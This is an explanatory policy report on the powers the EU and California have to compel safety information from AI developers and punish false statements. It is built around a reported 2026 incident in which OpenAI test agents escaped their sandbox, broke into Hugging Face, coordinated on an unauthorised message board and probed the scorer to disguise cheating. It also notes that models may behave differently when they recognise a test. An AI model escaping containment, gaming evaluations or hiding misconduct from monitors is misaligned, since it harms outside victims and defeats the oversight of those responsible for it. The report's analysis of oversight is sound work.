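# Legal powers to compel information from AI developers and to punish false safety statements

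## Why regulators depend on what AI developers tell them

Governments get most of what they know about the safety of an advanced AI model from its developer, the company that built it. The developer chooses the training data, runs most of the safety tests, decides which safeguards to switch on, and keeps the records of what went wrong. A few public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test some models themselves. Most regulators lack the staff and access to do this, so they rely on what developers write. The European Union and California have passed laws meant to make those accounts fuller and more truthful, and older American laws against deception also apply to them. All of these laws are difficult to apply because the developer usually holds the evidence needed to check its answers.

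### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, often over many hours. The test measured how good the models were at hacking, so OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products have. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company, and OpenAI didn't notice the attack for about a week.

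Hugging Face was the first to discover the incident, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, was the first public report of it. The company had detected an intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement. It had determined that an autonomous AI system carried out the intrusion from start to finish, but did not know which model was responsible.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd activity on the company's internal network, which they had no reason yet to connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the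 break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Connecting the two incidents required records from both companies. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were behind the attack.

OpenAI disclosed the rest in stages. On 28 July it added that the more capable of the two models was an internal research prototype it had never planned to release, and that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services. On 26 August it published the technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). There the company disclosed that in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team had already seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

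Officials mostly learned of the hack from these posts, as the public did. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, told The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But at a hearing on 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the state's AI safety law, SB 53, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, which covered the hearing, also reported that the state's attorney general had announced an investigation.

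### What the developer holds

To judge whether a model is safe, a regulator would want to know how it performed in tests, what safeguards it has, how it was trained, how the developer uses it internally, and what has gone wrong so far. The Hugging Face case is relevant to all five.

Tests are one example of this dependence. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. The evaluation in this incident had 898 tasks. When OpenAI reviewed past runs of it, it found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. This is a strong clue that things went wrong because agents kept looking for other ways to get through tasks that may have been impossible, and only somebody with access to all the runs could have found it. OpenAI had also let some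 agents work on a problem for far longer than its products allow, so an outsider testing the public version would not have seen the same behaviour.

Safeguards are hard to judge from outside because a developer can have them and not be using them. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on much of its internal work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI also went back through its training records, which nobody outside the company has. It found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of this probing.

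Internal use of AI models may be the hardest kind of use for outsiders to see. Public information about a model usually comes from its system card, which the developer publishes with the model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A model that only a few staff use will normally not get a system card, and outsiders cannot query it or be sure that it exists.

Incidents are a partial exception, because victims have their own evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events, but the log did not show whose model was responsible. If a model escapes without harming anyone outside the developer, no victim can come forward. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Other developers may have had none, or may have kept quiet about them.

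Verification means checking a developer's claim against evidence the developer does not control, by testing, inspection or audit. This standard is hard to meet. OpenAI wrote in August that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI relied on its own records and had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors in its review. The outside researchers it invited in had agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were. A regulator therefore has little besides OpenAI's own statement with which to judge the claim.

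### Four legal tools

A duty to publish makes documents available to everyone. SB 53, for instance, requires the largest developers to publish an account of how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A rival, a journalist or a former employee can compare that account with what they know, at no cost to the regulator. But lawmakers must decide in advance what it should cover, and some of the most useful material is too sensitive to publish. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Developers instead send summaries to the state in confidence.

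A duty to answer questions lets regulators obtain information that developers do not publish. The main example is Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU the power to demand documents and information. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's 37-page report left out the prompt, the instructions its researchers had given the agents. The company did not respond when asked about it. A regulator with a power to compel answers, unlike a reporter, could have demanded one. But somebody must first think of the question, and in June 2026 no official had any reason to ask OpenAI whether its agents were leaving each other messages. A duty to report incidents avoids this problem by setting the question in advance, but what developers must report then depends on how the law defines an incident, as California discovered.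 Under both duties, the regulator still relies on the developer's answer.

Inspection can reveal things the developer has misread or does not know. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test, and that all the evidence suggested they were fixated on solving it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then put three researchers on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their findings appeared as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The two groups told Forlini that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make the cheating look legitimate. This is worse than stealing answers because the agents were trying to conceal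 their cheating. OpenAI's August account also describes agents carrying on after they had the answer.

But METR and Redwood were there at OpenAI's invitation. Their remit excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, and they concentrated on a single week of July. The European Commission also depended largely on developers' consent until its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported earlier in the year that the Commission was pressing Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and that a spokesperson had promised the new powers would secure it if needed. A regulator with a legal right of entry doesn't need an invitation, but it still needs specialists. The three who spent six days on the OpenAI investigation were a small team for an incident involving hundreds of agents.

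Unlike the other duties, a ban on false statements does not by itself produce information. It penalizes lying in the documents and answers that developers provide under those duties and, depending on the law, in blog posts they publish voluntarily. It requires almost nothing of a regulator until there is a case to bring. Someone must then prove that the statement was false, using evidence from a source such as a victim's logs, an inspector, or an employee willing to talk. The ban also does not affect a developer that says nothing.

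### Mistakes, lies and silence

Suppose that on 18 July a regulator had asked OpenAI whether any of its models had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI had answered no. The answer would have been false, but whether it would have been wrongful depends on what OpenAI knew and what it ought to have known.

A false statement is an honest error if the speaker believes it and has taken reasonable care to get it right. It is negligent if the speaker believes it but would have known it was false had they taken reasonable care. It is a knowing falsehood if the speaker knows it is untrue. Many laws also recognize recklessness, which falls between negligence and knowing falsehood and applies when the speaker does not care whether the statement is true.

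According to OpenAI's published timeline, the company made the connection on 20 July, so the imagined answer of 18 July was not a lie, but the same answer on 22 July would have been. It is harder to say whether the earlier answer was an honest error or a negligent one. A team had seen warning signs in May, and OpenAI had opened a security incident on 5 July after the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. But the people handling that incident did not know about the message board, and the agents had exploited software flaws that nobody had previously reported. In a passage of its technical report that Forlini quotes, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In its summary the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which would be much more useful to a lawyer arguing negligence.

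A company knows things through its staff, and here some staff knew in May what others did not know in July, which raises the question of whose knowledge counts. If a law punishes only knowing lies, a developer has some reason to keep bad news from the people who sign its statements, or to avoid looking for it. Punishing negligence encourages developers to find bad news and pass it on, but risks penalising people for failing to foresee something new. SB 53 exempts a statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Neither kind of penalty can make a developer disclose a fact it does not have.

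A law can generally punish silence only where there is a duty to speak, and KQED found no mandatory public disclosure rule that covered this incident. To cover half-truths as well as falsehoods, statutes tend to forbid statements that are "materially false or misleading", meaning untrue, or likely to create a false impression, on a point that matters to the person relying on them. It can be hard to tell whether a statement is misleading. OpenAI wrote in its July announcement, for example, that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert of 19 July did concern activity inside OpenAI, but a hurried reader could think that the company had caught the break-in at Hugging Face. The next paragraph credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, so a charge of deception would be weak.

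The July posts also did not mention the sightings in May. The significance of that omission depends on whether the people who wrote the posts knew about the sightings by then. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when is still "an open question".

### Trust but verify

California had commissioned advice on this problem well before the incident. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill that would have required annual outside audits. That same month, he asked three academic and policy leaders to study how to govern advanced AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They argued that developers understand their models best, so policy should start by getting them to disclose what they know and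 then enable outsiders to check it.

The paper cites evidence that disclosure was falling short. An index that graded 14 major developers on openness in 2024 gave average scores of 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers did to reduce them and 15% for the effects of models once in use. But the paper's main argument for the second half of the slogan comes from the history of tobacco companies, which confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research and spent decades casting doubt on them in public. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, for payments estimated at $200 billion or more over the first 25 years. The evidence linking smoking to lung cancer dated from the 1950s, so even a penalty that large came too late to make the companies honest in the meantime.

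Bommasani and colleagues also pointed out that even honest developers can share only what they know, and that developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models. OpenAI's week of ignorance in July 2026 supports this point. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents. They thought verification would also benefit honest developers, since a company that can prove its safety practices is less exposed to lawsuits.

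SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the report came out, relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It requires them to disclose information and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it does not require outside audits. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The EU has given its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, stronger powers on paper, but staffing is a problem. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

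Inspectors are scarce, and training more of them takes longer than raising fines by statute. Can the threat of punishment make developers' statements reliable enough to replace the checks that regulators lack the staff to make?

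## The EU's power to demand information from AI developers

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to put written questions to developers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 101 allows it to fine them for misleading answers. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Developers of new models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

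### What the Commission can ask for

Article 91 applies only to developers ("providers" in the Act's wording), wherever they are based. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs an online guide to the Act, a developer comes under these rules when it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Commission cannot use Article 91 to demand records from a victim, a cloud host or an outside tester. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission would need the victim to volunteer half of the evidence.

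According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require a developer to write, as well as any further information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying with the AI Act.

Article 53 covers general-purpose models of all sizes. The developer must keep technical documentation up to date, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. That exemption does not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training used more than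 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 also requires developers of models in this category to test them, assess and reduce their risks, record and report serious incidents, and keep them secure.

These duties make Article 91 easier to use. An official can ask for a document that the law requires without knowing what is in it, and a developer that cannot produce the document has broken another rule.

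Developers can show how they meet their duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. But the Commission has promised signatories more trust, as the Future of Life Institute noted, and will focus on whether they follow the code. Developers that have not signed can expect more requests and will have to give more detail, according to Lawfare, which in May 2026 named Meta as the most prominent of them. The code also gives officials more precise commitments to ask about. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, and their commitments include reassessing risks after a serious incident, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The Commission can ask to see the reassessment.

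A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also warn the developer about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. People with legal authority to represent the company must reply. Lawyers may reply for them, but the company remains fully responsible for what the lawyers send.

The Commission's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also start the process. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can ask for information through a rapporteur, the member handling the matter, if at least a third of its members agree. Under the rules reproduced in Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*, the AI Office then assesses whether to send the request to the developer, and the information must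 be necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. The panel can also issue a formal alert about a dangerous model if a simple majority agrees, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

These powers produce written answers from the company. The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that the Commission can conduct interviews and inspections under two other EU laws on digital companies, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. The AI Act gives it no direct power to do either, except where it takes over the role of a national market surveillance authority. The Commission therefore cannot normally question two engineers separately to see whether their accounts agree. Its main way of checking an answer is to evaluate the model under Article 92.

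### What the Commission can fine

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* page reproduces the official text on fines. The Commission can fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" does any of the following:

- breaks the relevant rules of the Act;
- fails to comply with an Article 91 request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to take a measure that the Commission has requested under Article 93, such as reducing a risk or withdrawing a model;
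- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The word "negligently" means that a developer can be liable for a false answer that it believed. If the Commission's powers had already applied on 18 July, a case over OpenAI's hypothetical denial of the break-in would have depended on how carefully the company had checked. A company that never asked its own engineers would have a weak defence. A developer that searched properly and still got the answer wrong should escape a fine, but the Act does not define a proper search, and there is no court ruling on Article 101 to guide developers.

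The word "incomplete" allows the Commission to punish some omissions. A developer that truthfully described a July break-in but left out warning signs from May would have given an incomplete answer if the question covered May. A vague question makes it harder to prove that the answer was incomplete.

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Lawfare estimated that it would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

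The same commentary mistakenly gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that ignore information requests or deny access to a model. Those figures come from Article 99(5) (reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*), which covers misleading information given to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for everything on the list above. If the lower figures applied, Alphabet's maximum fine would fall by more than €6 billion, and the maximum fine for lying about a breach of the Act would be lower than the maximum for the breach itself.

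When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate and dissuasive. The Commission must also consider any commitments the developer has made, either in a code of practice or as binding promises to reduce a risk. These presumably count in the developer's favour, although a broken promise could reasonably count against it. Article 101 has no formula for converting these factors into a sum.

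The article also mentions periodic penalty payments, which usually grow until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them and grants no separate power to impose them. A developer that stalls may therefore face only a single fine, which it may prefer to handing over a damaging document.

### From a bad answer to a fine

The Commission can request information without opening proceedings. To impose a fine later, it must follow the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, which requires it to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written defence. The defence can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence, and must be correct, complete and not misleading.

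The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents on the Commission's file without redactions, on condition that they do not pass them on. Neither the developer nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal papers. A developer that has only just received a request for information has fewer rights under the regulation. The Commission must take the circumstances into account when it sets the deadline, and it may extend the deadline if the developer asks in time and gives reasons.

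False answers often come to light late, for instance when an employee leaves or an incident exposes them. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including a new request for information, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless a court case extends it. A developer that lied in September 2026 could be fined as late as 2031, or 2036 if the Commission kept investigating. The Commission can also reopen a case it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

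Developers can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over it. The court can decide the right amount for itself and cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

This procedure is slow by the standards of AI development, but in urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence so far appears to show one, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

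### The August 2026 requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, wrote that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggested. He added that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

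Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The Commission asked developers how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent these safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models but not to others, because it had already been in close contact with the others in the preceding months.

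More than 30 companies received questions about copyright after either failing to publish a summary of their training data or leaving informal questions unanswered. A developer must post this summary on its website by the time the model goes on the EU market, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*. Officials can therefore see whether a summary exists, but they have no comparable way to check a developer's description of how it guards its models.

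On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It did not name the companies, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests were a preliminary step that could lead to a formal investigation, so receiving one did not mean that the Commission suspected a breach.

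Two recipients were publicly identified in October. On the 14th, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The OpenAI case concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the Anthropic case concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) recounted that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

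These may be the August letters or later ones. In a speech in Dublin on the day of the Euronews report, Virkkunen listed the same subjects as in August: security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. She did not name the companies. She had told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The developers' answers are not public. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Euronews report contained no response from either company and no finding that either had broken the Act. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the prospect of a fine produced better information than the companies had volunteered.

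### Can a developer ignore a "simple" request?

In EU competition law, a company can ignore a "simple" request for information without risking a fine, but it can be fined heavily for a misleading answer, as some companies have been in merger cases. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel a reply. Article 91 resembles the competition rules for simple requests. A request under it must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but need not mention a fine for not replying.

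Under Article 101, however, failing to comply with an Article 91 request is itself a ground for a fine, and Article 91 does not divide requests into simple and binding ones. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said requests "will become mandatory", according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, warned its clients in August that failing to comply with a request could lead to a fine.

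The text allows the Commission to fine a developer for refusing to provide information, but in practice the Commission will probably ask twice. Euractiv reported that if a developer does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and that the developer then risks a fine for not replying. The Commission took a similar approach to Microsoft's search engine Bing in 2024 under the Digital Services Act. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context*, Bing did not respond to a request sent in March. In May the Commission sent a legally binding request with a deadline of 27 May and the threat of sanctions.

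If the Commission fined a developer for ignoring a single simple request, the developer could argue that the request contained no warning of such a fine. It could not make that argument if it had sent a misleading answer. Ignoring the first request may therefore be safer than answering it carelessly, but it could still be a poor strategy because it invites a binding request and perhaps an evaluation of the model.

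### Models still in testing

A developer's duty to answer may also depend on which model the question concerns. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The summer's incidents happened during tests, and one of the OpenAI models was a prototype not meant for release.

Bot Mutiny reported that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought its drafters did not foresee agents escaping during tests, and he called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on the point. He said the Act is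 a product law built on ideas such as placing something on the market, which are hard to apply when a model reaches the outside world without anyone releasing it.

In September the Commission told Soares that developers' duties to manage systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The following month an unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower answer: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." In the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official thought the Hugging Face case met this condition, and Euronews noted that the incident had affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

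The Act gives the broader position some support. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. The developer may learn this well before release, so at least one duty begins during development. Examining how a developer tested and secured a model that it later sells also makes sense, since much of the risk assessment has to happen before the sale. But this reasoning does not easily extend to a prototype that the developer will never sell. For such a prototype, the Commission has to rely on the escape itself, and the definition does not mention escapes.

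The Commission has already applied its reading to incident reports. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report that the Act required about an incident in May. OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Act could require a report only if it covered the incident.

This dispute affects Article 91 because any further information the Commission requests must be necessary for assessing compliance with the Act. A developer could argue that it has no duties regarding an exempt model and so doesn't have to answer questions about it. The Commission can avoid part of the problem by asking about models that the developer already sells in the EU. Its August questions about security, outside testing and monitoring would all apply to those models. If a developer refused to discuss an unreleased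 prototype, the Commission would have to fine the developer and defend its reading of the Act before the Court of Justice.

### Dialogue before demands

The European Commission prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office and a developer discuss how the developer assesses and reduces the risks of its models. The Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". They began in the year before the powers took effect, and the Commission said it would continue them afterwards, turning to formal powers where dialogue was not sufficient.

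The Commission says that these talks clarify questions and help developers improve their practices, and that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice and are following it. Dialogue also suits the AI Office, which is small and has about 40 people working on AI safety. Formal demands bring lawyers into writing the answers. Wilson Sonsini advised developers to set up legal review and accuracy checks for replies to the AI Office. These checks should reduce errors, but engineers are likely to be franker in a technical meeting than in a letter that could lead to a fine.

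The critics can point to what happened when the Commission could rely only on dialogue. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, even the training-data summary that the Act makes mandatory. Some smaller developers had been more forthcoming. The companies with the most advanced models were therefore among the least responsive to dialogue. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the AI Office also found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient.

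Lawfare argued before August that relying too much on informal engagement would strain the Commission's credibility, and that developers would base their compliance spending on the Commission's first moves. It compared the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect but imposed no fines in the first year. The Commission sent its first requests under the AI Act faster than that, and its tone has hardened. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

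Choosing informal dialogue over a formal request may also affect whether a developer that lies can be fined. Article 101 mentions misleading information alongside Article 91 requests, so it is most naturally read as covering answers to those requests, not false statements in an informal meeting. The Commission might still have a case, because the Act separately obliges developers to cooperate with it. The Future of Life Institute thinks it highly plausible that breaching procedural duties like this one can also lead to a fine. A formal request removes the doubt and gives officials a written question to compare with the answer later.

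Other critics want the Commission to do more than request information. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the demands for training-data summaries a necessary first step, but wrote that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act". Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that developers can simply say they have fixed a problem, or that they have shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators spell out what they could require in response, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem.

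## The EU's power to test AI models itself

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to test a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. A developer that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that gives misleading answers. Under Article 93, the Commission can also demand that a developer change a model or remove it from the EU market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but as of early December the Commission did not appear to have opened an Article 92 evaluation.

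### Grounds for a test

Under one of the two grounds for an evaluation on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Officials must therefore ask for information before they test, and a developer could resist a test by arguing that its answers were sufficient. By October the Commission had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. If it finds their replies inadequate, it can use this ground to test their models.

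The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. It doesn't have to request information first, but the model must belong to the systemic-risk category. The panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, as the Future of Life Institute explains. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* reports that the panel has 60 members, whose two-year terms began in June 2026. At least 31 of them would therefore have to agree to an alert.

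National regulators can ask the Commission to use its powers, and companies that build products on a model can file complaints. The Future of Life Institute thinks these companies are in a good position to spot problems because they have some of the developer's technical documentation and know the model better than ordinary users do.

The AI Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before any evaluation, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. Article 92 doesn't set out a pre-release evaluation stage, although The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before they are released in the EU.

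### What a developer has to open up

The Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API), which paying customers already use to send prompts to a model from their own software and receive its answers. Article 92 also allows access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, this can include access to the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while somebody is using it. Access can extend to everything that the developer's own employees have.

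These deeper kinds of access allow different tests. Testers using an API can see how a model behaves with its safeguards on. If they can use the weights, they could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so that a developer cannot offer access too slow for a serious test. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. A developer that could read the evaluators' prompts might adjust its model or safeguards to handle them.

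Before requesting access, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. The dialogue may help officials work out what access they need, and it gives the developer a chance to persuade them not to test the model. Like a request for information, an invitation to a dialogue restarts the time limit for imposing a fine.

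A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and warn of the fine for refusing. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", so the Commission would not need to prove that the model was unsafe. But Article 92 does not allow officials to seize a model. A developer with something very damaging to hide might prefer to pay the fine, although it would then risk losing access to the EU market under Article 93.

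### Outside experts

The Commission can hire evaluators through public procurement or choose them from a standing list after an open call. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Developers may object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management or staff the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts with the developer in question or any other over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. They still create a difficulty, because the people with the most practice at testing advanced models often gained it by working with the companies that build them. Lawfare described the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. The office has held a workshop on the problem and wrote it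 up in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### What a test can show

Tests are best suited to checking claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Suppose a developer states in a system card that its model cannot break into a well-defended network without human help. If the Commission's testers get the model to do it, the statement is false. If they fail, the statement may be true, or the testers may have lacked the time, tools or skill. Tests can therefore refute a claim that a model is safe much more easily than they can confirm it.

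Testers could also repeat the developer's own tests and compare the results. A large difference would give officials a precise question to ask under Article 91, and the developer could face a fine for a misleading answer. The difference wouldn't prove that the developer had lied about its results, because scores depend on the instructions, tools and time a model gets. An outsider who gave the model less time could report a lower score in good faith.

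An expert with access to the source code can settle some narrower points. For example, if a developer reports that it filters certain requests, the expert can check whether the filter exists and what triggers it.

### What a test would miss

Many safety claims are about the company more than the model. Testing OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face break-in would not have shown that the company had left its monitors off during the evaluation, or that some staff had seen warning signs in May. For that, officials would have needed logs and internal messages. They can request these under Article 91, but they would depend on the developer to find and hand over the right ones.

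Unreleased models are another gap, because it is disputed whether the Act covers them. The Commission argues that a prototype comes under the Act if it escapes. Even if that is right, officials could not demand a test until the model had escaped, and they might not know before then that it existed.

Testing released models is a poor substitute for testing internal ones, because an internal prototype can be more capable, as it was in the July incident. Developers also update released models, so a test result can soon be out of date. In September the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

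A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Test scenarios tend to be tidier than real work, and a model that notices this may follow rules it would break elsewhere. Testers with only API access would see the good behaviour and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model behaves the same way in real use. Testers who can read the model's written reasoning can look for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Those who can modify its internal state can try to suppress the patterns associated with recognising tests and see whether its behaviour changes, though this is still a research technique and requires specialists. More realistic tests would also help, but the best material for them is the developer's records of how people use the model.

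The AI Office is looking into a broader kind of inspection called "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work with a developer over an extended period and have employee-like access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. In the call, the Office asks whether evaluators should see models that the developer uses only internally, training data, logs of internal use, monitoring systems and incident records, which together make up most of what a test of the public model would miss.

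The call also raises questions about the grounds on which a developer might redact or delay evaluators' findings, and about how a report could indicate whether the missing material affects its conclusions. These questions matter for any check on a developer's honesty, because an evaluator who finds a false statement but may not publish it helps only those who can read the full report. In an Article 92 evaluation, those readers would include the Commission.

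### From a test result to a recall

Article 93 sets out what the Commission can ask of a developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

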